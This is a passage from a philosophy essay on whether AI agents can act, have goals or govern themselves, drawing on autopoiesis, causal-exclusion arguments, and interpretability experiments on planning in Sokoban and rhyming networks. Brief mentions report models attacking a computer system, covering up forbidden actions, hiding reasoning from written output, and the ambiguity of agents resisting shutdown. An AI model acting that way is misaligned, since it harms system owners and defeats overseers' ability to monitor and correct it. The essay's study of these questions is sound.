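Human goals are harder to explain in this way. A prisoner on hunger strike acts for himself if anyone does, yet pursuing his goal may kill him. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice in nature by its benefit to offspring and relatives, and treats human suicide as a curious exception that takes considerable effort.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) give a better answer in *Transforming Agency*. They think self-production can happen at more than one level. A person is also a network of habits, which last only because the person keeps exercising them. Their example is a philosopher who works hard to get a paper right because he thinks of himself as a philosopher. The prisoner may likewise be preserving the kind of person he is at the expense of his body. That would explain his hunger strike, but it would also mean that the self being preserved need not be a metabolism.

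### Jaeger on algorithmic mimicry

Jaeger thinks that present AI only imitates what living things do, and proposes replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "algorithmic mimicry". An organism's basic goal is to stay alive, and nobody gave it that goal. An algorithm's goal comes, however indirectly, from the people who wrote its instructions, chose its data and set its objective. He concludes that an algorithm always acts on behalf of somebody else.

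He also denies that larger models will change this. "Agency is not a matter of size or scale", he writes, but of organisation. A long calculation can surprise us, but the instructions and the computer stay fixed while it runs. A cell's processes, by contrast, keep rebuilding the structures that guide them. More parameters or training data would make the calculation more complex without giving the system this circular organisation.

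The contrast is less sharp for recent agents than for a plain language model. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested could edit their own operating instructions. But they could not make or repair the computers they ran on, and this is the strongest part of Jaeger's argument. Computer engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one machine can run any program. A cell has no such separation, because it uses its genes to build the molecular machinery that reads them.

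Jaeger concedes that algorithms can imitate self-production, and mentions John von Neumann's self-reproducing automata and programs whose operations redefine the program's own rules. But he says the AI systems in use don't work this way. He also doubts that a simulated organism would be alive, partly because Robert Rosen and others have argued mathematically that every simulation of a living thing must leave something out. Researchers in artificial life still dispute whether a purely computational system could be autopoietic. Jaeger thinks a real artificial agent would have to make its own hardware according to its own needs, and he expects it would come from a biological laboratory. His objection is therefore to how present AI is organised, and would not apply to every artificial system.

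Jaeger's predictions about what algorithms can do have done badly. He said they could deal with only three of the seven components of general intelligence he listed: reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning. The other four included using common sense and coping with ambiguity. Barandiaran and Almendros, who share his view that language models are not agents, report that such models have passed tests designed to detect common sense and can explain jokes. These results count against the connection Jaeger made between general intelligence and agency. But they don't affect his claim that the models have nothing at stake, since a system could be extremely capable without depending on its own activity to exist.

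### Whether a language model is an individual

Barandiaran helped write the theory of agency that Tomczyk reports. He and Almendros apply its three conditions (individuality, having one's own norms and being the source of one's activity) to ChatGPT.

People who hold this view find it hard even to say which individual they should test when they consider a language model. The candidates are the text that passes through the model, the fixed set of operations that transforms the text, and the hardware, which works the same way whatever program it runs. None of these produces or maintains itself. A bacterium doesn't raise this problem, because its own activity separates it from the water around it.

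Barandiaran and Almendros also think ChatGPT has no norms of its own, since its developers defined what counted as an error in training and it risks nothing by being wrong. They add that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it to check. This is out of date as a description of behaviour, because reasoning models often catch an error halfway through an answer and start again. They can still make the separate objection that the standard for an error came from outside the model.

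Barandiaran and Almendros are more generous about whether a language model is the source of its activity. A plain language model only responds to prompts, and they compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to know what he is doing. But the model's output becomes part of its next input. If engineers also give it a memory, tools and a way to review its plans, it can partly shape the conditions under which it will act next. They conclude that such systems are partly the source of their activity but are still not genuine agents.

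They don't think this makes language models trivial. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks" and distinguish the operations of a machine, which we define by their results, from actions, which the agent defines for itself. Writing a summary can be an operation when a machine does it and an action when a person does. The distinction is useful if their theory is right, but it can't support the theory because it already assumes that only a self-producing system can have a purpose.

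### Eight criteria for being a cause

Potter and Mitchell ask when a whole system, and not just a part of it or something in its surroundings, causes what it does. They propose eight criteria, each of which a system can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Their examples are organisms, but they say other things might qualify too. They don't discuss AI, so the last column below applies their criteria to an AI agent that spends a day repairing software and keeps notes.

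| Criterion | What it requires | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy | A boundary that helps the system to stay out of equilibrium with its surroundings | Little: its computers use energy, but people build and power them |
| Persistence | Lasting through its own constant work | Little: its stored files last as a rock does |
| Endogenous activity | Activity from within, which outside events influence but do not dictate | Some: each step leads to the next, but a person or a timer starts it |
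| Holistic integration | Parts that depend on one another too closely to explain separately | Considerable within the network, much less between the network and its notes and tools |
| Low-level indeterminacy | Physics that does not fix the system's next state | The same physics as everything else, but engineers design chips to suppress its effects |
| Multiple realisability | Effects that depend on a pattern, whatever its exact physical details | High: the same model can run on different chips |
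| Historicity | A past that explains why the system responds to a signal as it does | High: training and notes have shaped its responses |
| Agent-level normativity | Standards of good and bad that apply to the whole system | Partial: training scores its whole answer, but it has no evident stake in the score |

A coding agent does best on the criteria that concern information. Potter and Mitchell illustrate multiple realisability with a neuron that fires if enough signals reach it within a short time. Many arrangements of signals would make it fire, so the overall pattern causes the firing rather than the exact arrangement. Similarly, a coding agent will probably do the same thing whether someone writes "the login page is broken" or "users can't sign in".

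Historicity concerns why a system treats a pattern as it does. Sugar triggers a bacterium's swimming because the bacterium's ancestors responded to sugar in this way and survived. Likewise, an error message may trigger an agent's search through the code because training rewarded similar responses. Potter and Mitchell usually describe a history in which the reward is survival, but they mention survival and reproduction only as an example of a standard for selection, so their account also allows for a history of training.

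Some defenders of this view connect normativity with the evolution of animals. Most cells in an animal's body no longer reproduce independently, so natural selection acts on the animal as a whole, and sugar or danger has a meaning for the whole animal. Training also acts on a model as a whole, based on its answers. But an animal's responses help keep it alive, while a model's answers do nothing to maintain the model. Even if developers keep good models and delete bad ones, it is the developers who maintain them.

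Low-level indeterminacy seems the least important of the eight criteria. Potter and Mitchell include it because it leaves room for higher-level causes, though they admit it isn't sufficient for such causes. But a pattern can make a difference in a deterministic system too, as the pressure in a tyre would. If we drop this criterion, the agent falls short mainly on thermodynamic autonomy and persistence.

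Potter and Mitchell call every criterion necessary, so their reasons for including a boundary and persistence matter. They say that a boundary stops a system's surroundings from pushing it around and lets it receive signals instead. A language-model agent already has this protection, since rain on the roof of the data centre has no effect on its work, but a message about rain might. Their reason therefore supports requiring a boundary, but not requiring the system to make it. Their case for persistence has a similar gap, because a system needs to last long enough to cause something, and a computer can do that without repairing itself.

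### Why robots so far lack free will

Farnsworth holds that a system can act for itself only if it makes itself. It needs a definite self, more than one possible action, and a way of choosing between them that isn't random. To choose, the system must predict how each action would affect it and compare the results against a goal it generates internally. Farnsworth relies on List for the claim that a system can have more than one possible future.

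Farnsworth thinks a small set of ordinary computing machines could do the computing an autonomous agent needs. He thinks present robots fall short mainly because they are not what the biologist Stuart Kauffman calls a "Kantian whole", a system whose parts exist only because of the whole. A Mars rover can travel alone on another planet, but people gathered its materials, assembled it and programmed its goal. Farnsworth calls it an extension of ourselves, like a sophisticated hammer. He says the rover and its human design team together do seem to have the necessary independence.

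In *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, Farnsworth explains that "internal control" has no real meaning unless a causal boundary separates the inside from the outside. This is a good reason to ask where a system ends, but it doesn't show that the system must have built itself. In his paper on robots, Farnsworth allows that material self-construction may not be essential to self-determination. He assumes that the pattern of control that accompanies self-construction is what matters. If so, a robot might have that pattern without having assembled its own body.

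Farnsworth also measures how deeply a system controls its goals. A bacterium that seeks sugar by fixed settings has one level of control. If it could adjust those settings to serve a further goal of its own, it would have two, which he considers enough for "deep" free will. He thinks that most or all vertebrates reach this level. But he accepts that no agent chose its highest goal, which must come from chance, natural selection or design. An organism therefore didn't choose its ultimate purpose any more than a robot did, and if it has any advantage over the robot, it is that its purpose is to maintain itself.

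### Two answers to one question

Engineers say that AI agents are becoming more autonomous, while Jaeger says they have no agency at all. In *Autonomy: a review and a reappraisal*, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) offer a way to reconcile these claims by distinguishing behavioural autonomy, a capacity for stable or flexible interaction with the surroundings, from constitutive autonomy. A system can have behavioural autonomy even if a designer decided what belongs to it and what it should achieve. Behavioural autonomy can involve more than operational autonomy, since some of the definitions they review also require the system to pursue goals or adapt to trouble.

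Behavioural autonomy is so broad that Froese and his colleagues cite a writer who applied the idea of an autonomous agent to a thermostat. Constitutive autonomy is more clearly defined, but it excludes nearly everything engineers build. They propose treating the two as dimensions of autonomy. In 2007 they judged that artificial agents had become more autonomous in their behaviour, but that most researchers had not tried to make them produce themselves. Today's language-model agents likewise can work for much longer than earlier agents but still don't produce themselves.

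Distinguishing the two properties resolves the part of the dispute that comes from calling both "autonomy". An engineer can say that this year's agent is more autonomous than last year's, and Jaeger can agree without changing his claims about cells. They still disagree about whether behavioural autonomy is enough for a system to act, which no definition can settle.

Froese and his colleagues also show that the idea of constitutive autonomy has never been entirely fixed. Varela separated it from autopoiesis in 1979. He required an autonomous system to be a network of interdependent processes that together form a distinct unit, but no longer required them to make anything physically. He thought a system is either autopoietic or not. Mark Bickhard, by contrast, thinks autonomy comes in degrees, depending on how much a system contributes to its own persistence.

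### Whether stakes require a metabolism

Suppose engineers build a robot that finds its own electricity, makes replacements for its worn parts and falls apart if it fails to do so. It has no metabolism, but its continued existence depends on what it does. If the bacterium counts as an agent because it has something at stake, so should the robot. On this objection, having something at stake is a functional property that many kinds of system could have, and life on Earth is only the first example.

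Several writers who are sceptical about present AI accept something close to this. Farnsworth leaves open the possibility of synthetic robots with free will, and Barandiaran and Almendros allow a self made of habits. In *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, Verschure (2026) says that present AI lacks "Endogenous Drive", an internal need to keep the system's essential conditions within bounds, from which the system forms its goals. He says the objectives of current systems come instead from rewards, further training and prompts. But he accepts determinism and thinks that engineers could in principle build the capacities he requires.

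The best reply is that designers can easily fake this function, so a stake can't be just another target in a program. A programmer could give a delivery robot a number called "health" and program the robot to keep it above 10. If the number fell to 9, nothing would happen to the robot unless she had programmed that too. She could delete the number and the robot would go on delivering parcels, whereas nobody can remove a bacterium's need for food without changing the bacterium.

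This reply works against the delivery robot but not against the robot that repairs itself, because no one could remove that robot's need for electricity and new parts by deleting a number. The reply supports a demanding version of the functional view, on which a system has a stake only if its existence really depends on what it does. A metabolism is one way to meet that condition, and I can't see why it should be the only one.

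Another of Jaeger's reasons for excluding programs is that people can store, erase and reload an algorithm without affecting how well it works, whereas a bacterium has to keep spending energy to survive. But some bacteria form spores that lie dormant for years, and clinics freeze human embryos and later thaw them. So a system that can be stopped and restarted may still have something at stake while it is running. A better reason to exclude language-model agents is that they do nothing to maintain themselves even while they run.

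Verschure looks for evidence in the behaviour of AI agents during incidents in 2026. Some agents that faced an unsolvable task judged their own utility to be "near zero", and he infers that they would have lost nothing even by shutting themselves down. We would expect this of a system with no stake in its own existence, but a person who had devoted their life to one project might say something similar after it failed. Resistance to being shut down would also be ambiguous, because an agent might resist only in order to finish its task. Engineers would learn more by finding out what the system depends on and whether its own activity provides it.

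By that test, current language-model agents don't act for their own sake as a bacterium does, but they could still be acting. The soldier's digging would be an action even if the trench did nothing for his survival, and a language-model agent might likewise pursue a goal without benefiting from it. To show that it is pursuing a goal, researchers would have to find a state inside it that represents the goal and affects its behaviour.

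## Whether goals and plans inside a machine cause what it does

Researchers could find a state inside a machine that represents its goal and still not know whether the state has any effect. A ship may carry a chart marked with its route even if the captain never looks at the chart and steers by the coastline. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim's argument implies that every goal, like the unread chart, has no effect unless the goal is identical to some physical state. Kim's argument allows that people have desires, whereas Malcolm concluded that a complete mechanism would leave them without any.

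### The exclusion argument

Suppose a delivery robot turns left at a crossroads, and we say it did so because its goal was to reach the bakery. Call the goal state G, the turn X, and the exact electrical state of the robot's circuits at that moment m1. Applied to the robot, Kim's argument runs as follows:

1. m1 is sufficient for X, because the laws of nature ensure that a robot in that electrical state turns left.
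2. G is distinct from m1, because other electrical states could also give the robot the goal of reaching the bakery.
3. If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing distinct from that cause also causes the event, unless the two are independent and each would have been enough.
4. G and m1 are not independent, because the robot has its goal only by being in a state such as m1.
5. Therefore G does not cause X.

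The exception in step 3 covers cases such as two stones hitting a window at the same instant, when either alone would have broken it. The goal isn't like a second stone, because nobody could add it to the robot separately from its circuits.

Kim himself denied step 2. If having a goal is just being in some state that plays a certain causal role, and m1 plays that role in this robot, then the robot's having the goal on this occasion is the same thing as its being in m1. The goal then causes whatever m1 causes. But on this view, "wanting to reach the bakery" no longer refers to a single kind of cause. A hungry pedestrian and a robot with different chips might both want to reach the bakery and turn left, but their goals would have no causal nature in common. Kim accepted this consequence, but many philosophers don't.

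### What makes the difference

In 2009 Christian List and Peter Menzies rejected step 3 instead. They thought that a sufficient condition for an event often isn't its cause, because it includes details that didn't matter. Suppose a lift has a limit of 600 kilograms and won't move because eight people weighing 640 kilograms in total have got in. The exact list of passengers and their weights is sufficient for the lift not to move. But if one of them had sent a slightly lighter colleague, the lift still wouldn't have moved, whereas it would have moved with a load under the limit. So the overload made the difference, not the exact list of passengers.

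List turns this idea into two tests for whether a mental state is the difference-making cause of an action:

- **Absence test:** without the state, the person would not have performed the action.
- **Presence test:** with the state, the person would also have performed the action in other similar circumstances.

His example is a committee member who raises his arm because he intends to vote "yes". His arm would have stayed down if he hadn't had that intention, and he would still have raised it with that intention if circumstances had been slightly different.

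To apply the tests to the robot, suppose that m2 and m3 differ from m1 only in details such as a slightly higher voltage on one wire, and that the robot has a different destination in n1.

| Electrical state | Goal | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| m1 (the actual state) | Bakery (G) | Turns left (X) |
| m2 | Bakery (G) | Turns left (X) |
| m3 | Bakery (G) | Turns left (X) |
| n1 | Post office (not G) | Turns right |

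To apply the absence test to m1, we imagine the smallest change that would have put the robot in a different state. A slightly different voltage is a smaller change than a new destination, so the robot would have been in m2 or m3 and still turned left, which means m1 fails the test. If the robot had lacked G, it would have been in n1 and turned right, so G passes. G also passes the presence test, because all three states that realise it lead to a left turn. So G made the difference to X and m1 did not, although m1 was sufficient for X. This conclusion is compatible with a complete physical explanation of the robot's movement.

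Malcolm's argument also required removing G while leaving m1 as it was, which would be like removing the overload from the lift without changing any of its passengers.

### When the answer fails

Whether G makes the difference depends on how the robot works. Suppose a faulty motor circuit lets it turn left only when a certain wire carries a low voltage, as it does in m1 but not in m2 or m3. In m2 or m3 the robot would go straight on, even though its destination was still the bakery. G then fails the presence test, and the voltage on the wire makes the difference. List and Menzies accepted that in cases like this, where the effect depends on exactly how a goal is realised, the physical state is the difference-making cause, not the goal.

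In another kind of case, m1 is the only nearby state that realises G, so any small change to the circuits would also destroy the goal. The robot would not have turned left if either m1 or G had been absent. Both make a difference to the turn, and neither excludes the other.

The presence test also raises a problem for List's separate requirement that an agent has alternatives. If Anna's state of mind at the party could lead her either to leave or to stay, that state fails the test for whichever she does. List could reply that she has alternatives while she is making up her mind, and that the intention she then forms causes her to leave. This seems right, but it doesn't explain why she formed that intention.

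A different problem is that a by-product of the robot's goal can accompany an action without causing it. Suppose a light on the robot's casing comes on whenever its destination is the bakery. Unscrewing the bulb and leaving everything else alone would not stop the robot from turning left, so the light does not cause the turn, even if the robot never turns left when the light is off. To find out whether a state causes an action, one has to change that state directly, because observing that the two go together is not enough.

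### Making a difference and producing

Some philosophers object that making a difference to an event is not the same as producing it. If your neighbour promises to water your plants and forgets, her failure makes a difference to whether they die, but nothing passes from her to the plants. Kim thought agency needs causes that produce their effects. On this view, the currents in the robot's circuits turn its wheels, and its goal is at best a fact on which the result depends, like the neighbour's failure.

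A decision can also produce an action without making a difference to whether it happens. In Frankfurt's example, Jones votes for his own reasons, but a device would have forced the same vote if he had wavered. His decision produced the vote, yet he would have voted the same way without it, so the decision seems to fail the absence test. But a theory that denies that Jones's decision caused his vote is mistaken. The best defence of the test is that a forced vote would not have been Jones's action, so without his decision he would not have performed the same action.

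The objection from production, however, applies equally to ordinary physical causes. If a car pulls to the left because of low pressure in a tyre, individual molecules do all the pushing, and many arrangements of molecules could realise the same pressure. The pressure is therefore related to the exact arrangement as G is to m1. Kim denied that his argument abolished ordinary causes, because a large object can do things that none of its parts can. A ten-kilogram table can crush something that a single molecule could not. But this reply doesn't show that the pressure is a cause, since the competing cause is the exact arrangement of all the molecules, not any one of them. Either the pressure is identical to that arrangement on this occasion, in which case the goal can be identical to m1, or Kim's argument excludes both the pressure and the goal as causes. Goals are therefore in no worse a position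 than pressures, which mechanics still relies on.

List also describes difference-making in terms of control variables, which are factors that systematically change an outcome when someone changes them. He quotes the philosopher John Campbell, who thought human actions have no control variables at the physical level. This fits the fact that giving people information usually influences them more effectively than interfering with their brains. Engineers have more access to the inside of a machine than to a brain. If a robot stores its destination in one part of its memory, they can change that part and predict where the robot will go. The contents of that part are then a control variable that is both a physical state and a representation of the destination. Researchers have looked for similar states in neural networks that nobody designed to have them.

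### Plans in a Sokoban-playing network

In the puzzle Sokoban, a player moves around an 8×8 grid with walls and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game over 250 million moves. Its designers didn't give it a model of the game to use for looking ahead. It still behaved as if it planned, and networks of this type solve more levels when they have extra time to compute. But a large set of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so the paper examines the network's internal workings.

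The researchers guessed that a network that plans would represent two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each fact could be up, down, left, right or never. They tested for these facts with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that make predictions from weighted sums of a network's internal values. The probes for a single square had only 160 adjustable numbers, so they were unlikely to be solving the puzzle themselves. Probes trained on the position of the board alone did far worse. The network's internal state therefore contained information about its future moves that a simple probe could not get from the board.

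The decoded values, drawn as arrows on the board, formed routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, each from both ends. In some examples the network first marked out a short route and then replaced it with a longer one, apparently because the short one was blocked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, the decoded routes predicted its later actions more accurately. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker than the rest because it consists largely of examples like the blocked route.

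At this point the arrows might still have been like the light on the robot's casing. Bush and colleagues therefore built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short one. They then changed its internal state at particular squares by the rule

g′ = g + wₖ

where g is the state at a square and wₖ is the pattern that the probe had learned for the value k. They added the pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the network went on to solve the level by the long route. In some levels the choice of route was for the player, and in others it was for a box. There were 200 levels of each kind, made from 25 designs in eight orientations. As a control, the researchers added patterns from untrained, random probes, scaled to a similar size. The table gives the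 average success rates for five trained and five random probes.

| Layer of the network | Player's route, trained probe | Player's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns sent the player on the longer route about three times in ten, perhaps because almost any disturbance can divert the network from the short one. Their results also varied greatly between random probes, with standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points for the player's route. The result for boxes in the first layer is therefore only modest evidence that the decoded plan affects what the network does, but the results for the player's route are hard to explain otherwise.

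The experiment is also relevant to the presence test. The same pattern worked in levels with different layouts, where the rest of the network's internal state must also have been different, so the plan's effect did not depend on one exact microstate.

The interventions changed the network's plan but not its goal, since it still put the boxes on the targets by a different route. Bush and colleagues did not find a separate state that represented the goal of solving the level. That goal may exist only in the way the whole network favours some routes over others. The researchers also found evidence of planning in a network with a different design, and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether networks in general learn to plan this way.

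### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models write one token at a time, but in March 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported that one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose some of its rhymes in advance. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the Anthropic researchers' main example. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with a line comparing hunger to a starving rabbit. The researchers examined the model with a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret. Parts that represented "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model had started the second line.

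The researchers then changed the plan. When they suppressed the parts for "rabbit", the model chose other rhymes much more often, as in "a powerful habit". When they injected a part for "green", the model ended the line with "green", although it doesn't rhyme with "grab it". Intervening in the same way at other positions in the text had no effect. The earlier words of the line also changed to fit the new ending, so that "starving" became "powerful" when "habit" replaced "rabbit". If the model had looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end, there would be no reason for those words to change.

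As Maar and colleagues point out, this evidence came from a small number of examples in one closed model, and nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the experiment. They therefore tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 opening lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ing" or "-ight", and recorded each open model's average internal state at the end of the lines in each family. To steer a model from "-ing" to "-ight", they took the difference between the two families' averages, multiplied it by 1.5 and added it to the model's state at a single token.

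Steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the models normally rhymed correctly, except in a few models that rhymed badly even without steering. One model had continued a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

They also checked whether the middle of a line prepared for its end. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the models supply the last word again. With nothing left to rhyme with, the models still produced a word from the intended family more often than chance, including in steered lines. A similar experiment used questions with one-word answers. When the researchers steered a model from "eye" towards "heart", for instance, it tended to write "a" instead of "an" before the noun. This happened in all 23 models.

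### Information that has no effect

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion about most open models. They trained probes on couplets written by models from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme word much better from the model's state at the line break than from its state at the next few tokens. In ordinary prose, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequency. Taken alone, these results might suggest that all three models planned their rhymes at the line break.

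They then replaced each model's state at the line break with its state from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in 63 per cent of samples at the most effective layer (95 per cent confidence interval 48 to 78 per cent). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect at any layer. Those models changed their rhyme only when the researchers replaced the state at the last word of the first line. So the state at the line break in both models contains information about the coming rhyme that hardly affects it, just as the light on the robot's casing carries information about the robot's destination.

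In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. Changing what these five carried from the rhyme word to the line break switched the rhyme in 57 per cent of samples, about nine-tenths of the full effect. Changing any one head alone had no measurable effect. A researcher who tested the heads only one at a time might have wrongly concluded that none mattered.

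The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, whereas steering at the first line's last word worked in every model. This leaves open what the state at that word represents. One poet might settle on "night" before she starts her second line, while another glances back at "fright" before every word and leaves room for a rhyme. If someone secretly changed "fright" to "pain", both would write different lines, but only the first poet would have had a particular word in mind. Most open models may be like the second poet. They prepare for a rhyme, which takes some looking ahead, but there is better evidence of a plan formed at the line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma3 27B. These experiments don't show how the much more capable models released since then write verse.

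Even an experiment that changes a network's internal state can mislead. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people in social situations, and found "activity" that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The result arose by chance because they had tested many brain regions without correcting for the number of tests. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that common interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

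The Sokoban study holds up fairly well against this warning. Its intervention experiment randomised the probes but not the network, so it lacked a control equivalent to the dead salmon. But Bush and colleagues also examined the network after each of the first 50 million-move stages of its training. The network began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could decode its plans well. An artefact of the probes would probably not have followed the network's abilities so closely.

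### From having a plan to owning it

The Sokoban network is a problem for people who are eliminativists only about AI, because it contains a state that plays the role of a plan. That state represents future moves, changes as the network computes, and affects what the network does.

This is much less than reflective autonomy. The Sokoban network can give up a route because a wall is in the way, but nobody has found anything in it that evaluates whether the boxes ought to be on the targets. In Frankfurt's terms, it is at best a wanton. It also followed routes that the experimenters imposed, which may suggest that it cannot tell its own plans from other people's. But the experimenters renewed part of their intervention at every step, so the network had little chance to return to the shorter route. A person might also carry out an intention implanted in his brain and sincerely believe it was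 his own.

Research on Claude is more relevant to this question. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models have a small, privileged set of internal representations among much more automatic processing. A model can report these representations and use them in reasoning that never appears in its output. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude can also change them on request, such as when asked to think about something, and this arrangement emerged in training without anyone designing it. Hugging Face's *J-Space* discusses an intervention that disrupted a model's ability to report a fact about Spanish and reason flexibly with it, but left its automatic use of that fact intact.

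To assess its own goals, a system must be able to reason about them, not merely be steered by them. A representation that a model can report and reason with is a better candidate for a goal it could assess than a route in the Sokoban network. But a model can report a goal without endorsing it, just as a clerk can recite a company policy without having considered whether it is good. To find endorsement, researchers would have to identify a state in which the model assesses one of its goals, change that assessment, and see whether the model then keeps the goal. The experiments on rhymes and Sokoban did not include this test.

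### Whether better interpretability would remove agency

List thinks we have reason to credit a complex AI system with choice if we can't in practice explain it without referring to goals. Interpretability researchers are trying to make explanations without goals feasible. If they succeeded, this reason would disappear, and agency might seem to have been only a name for what we didn't yet understand. People similarly stopped explaining lightning by the anger of a god when they learned about electricity.

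The best reply is that a mechanism may contain goals. Before anyone looked inside the Sokoban network, the evidence that it planned came from its behaviour, and a sceptic could reasonably say that it was following rules of thumb. A better mechanistic explanation then made planning more credible, because the explanation included routes, targets and changes of route. Plans therefore differ from the god of lightning, who has no place in an explanation based on electricity.

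List describes a chess computer as a fixed rule, but adds in a footnote that if the rule can only be stated by referring to the function that scores how good each move is, describing the computer this way arguably doesn't eliminate choice.

A critic could point out that the Sokoban network can also be described completely by listing every weight and operation, without mentioning a route, and that this list is enough to calculate each move. But someone who had only the list could calculate the result for each level separately without noticing that the same small pattern, added in hundreds of different levels, usually sends the player the long way round. That effect is still a fact about the network, however much we learn about the weights.

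Interpretability could also show that a system never had a goal. If the Sokoban network had turned out to contain an enormous table of positions and moves, we would have had to conclude that it had never planned, just as ELIZA never wished to comfort its users. But if a model had one mechanism that looks ahead and a hundred that don't, there might be no good answer to whether the whole system had a plan.

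Nobody can yet examine the whole of a leading language model in this way. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which long tried to explain a model's mechanisms completely, now spends more of its time on practical questions, such as why a model attacked a real computer system or tried to cover up something it wasn't allowed to do. Answering these questions often depends on finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The text a model writes is becoming a less reliable guide to this, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

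If investigators found an internal state that represented hiding a mistake, and the model stopped hiding mistakes when they suppressed that state, they would have found a part of the mechanism that also worked as a goal. This would be true even if "thinking", which Lindsey puts in quotation marks, is only a convenient word.

The lack of a complete account of how language models work is not itself evidence that they are agents. Meteorologists don't have a complete account of storms either, but that doesn't suggest that storms have goals. An explanation based on goals needs its own evidence, such as correct predictions of what a system will do after someone changes its goal.

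## Whether being designed and trained by others rules out self-government

Suppose researchers found a goal inside a language model, changed it, and correctly predicted what the model would do next. A critic could accept that the goal causes the model's behaviour but deny that it is the model's own, because the model's developers put it there. This objection doesn't depend on whether the model can be explained mechanically. If a god had chosen all the desires of an angel with no parts, we could still doubt that the angel governed itself.

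Self-government here means reflective autonomy. The worry is that a system might examine its goals carefully and approve of them only because somebody arranged for it to do so. Philosophers of free will have long used stories about manipulated people to discuss this possibility.

### Professor Plum

Derk Pereboom's 2001 book *Living Without Free Will* tells four versions of a story in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for his own advantage. In every version Plum weighs his reasons before he acts. No irresistible urge drives him, he is content to act on selfish reasons, and he would have spared her if his reasons had been different enough. The versions differ only in the source of his selfishness. The last column of the table, which is not part of Pereboom's argument, gives the closest counterpart in AI.

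| Case | Source of Plum's selfish reasoning | Closest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists act on his brain by remote control as he deliberates | Researchers alter a model's internal state while it works |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life | Developers train a model towards an objective they chose |
| 3 | His family and community trained him strictly before he could resist | Developers train a model on a description of the character they want |
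| 4 | He had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world | None so far, since people train every model for some purpose |

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't responsible for killing someone when neuroscientists control his brain. Plum still doesn't seem responsible if they did their work when he was born, or if his family did it instead. But then it is hard to see why an ordinary upbringing would make him responsible if it also determined what he would do. Pereboom thinks the best explanation of all four verdicts is that causes beyond Plum's control determined his decision. He concludes that nobody is responsible for anything if determinism is true.

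### The goddess and the zygote

In Alfred Mele's 2006 book *Free Will and Luck*, nobody tampers with a brain. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She lives in a deterministic universe and knows its laws and its exact present state. She works out that if she puts together a zygote from certain atoms and places it in a woman called Mary, it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Diana makes the zygote and never intervenes again. Ernie grows up sane, thoughtful and self-controlled, and thirty years later he decides after careful deliberation to do what she wanted. The argument from this story has three steps:

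1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie is neither free nor responsible.
2. Ernie's origin doesn't differ in any way that matters here from that of an ordinary person in a deterministic universe.
3. Therefore nobody in a deterministic universe is free or responsible.

Mele takes no side on whether free will is compatible with determinism. A compatibilist will probably say that Ernie is free. If the same atoms had come together in Mary by chance, and the resulting man had lived the same life and had the same thoughts, it would be strange for him to be free when Ernie was not.

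### Why the stories don't separate machines from people

A language model resembles Plum and Ernie more closely than most people do, because its developers choose its training for a purpose, compare several versions and release the one whose behaviour they prefer. But both arguments rely on the premise that there is no relevant difference between manipulated people and everyone else, so if they succeed, they count against human freedom as well as machine autonomy. Anyone who thinks that people govern themselves but designed machines can't has to reject that premise and say what the difference is.

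Manipulation seems to undermine self-government whether or not a designer intended the result. In Pereboom's thought experiment, neuroscientists control a man called Plum. Pereboom then replaced the neuroscientists with a machine that had formed by chance, and Plum seems no freer. Similarly, if a computer fault happened to give a model the same goal that its developers would have given it, the model wouldn't govern itself any better.

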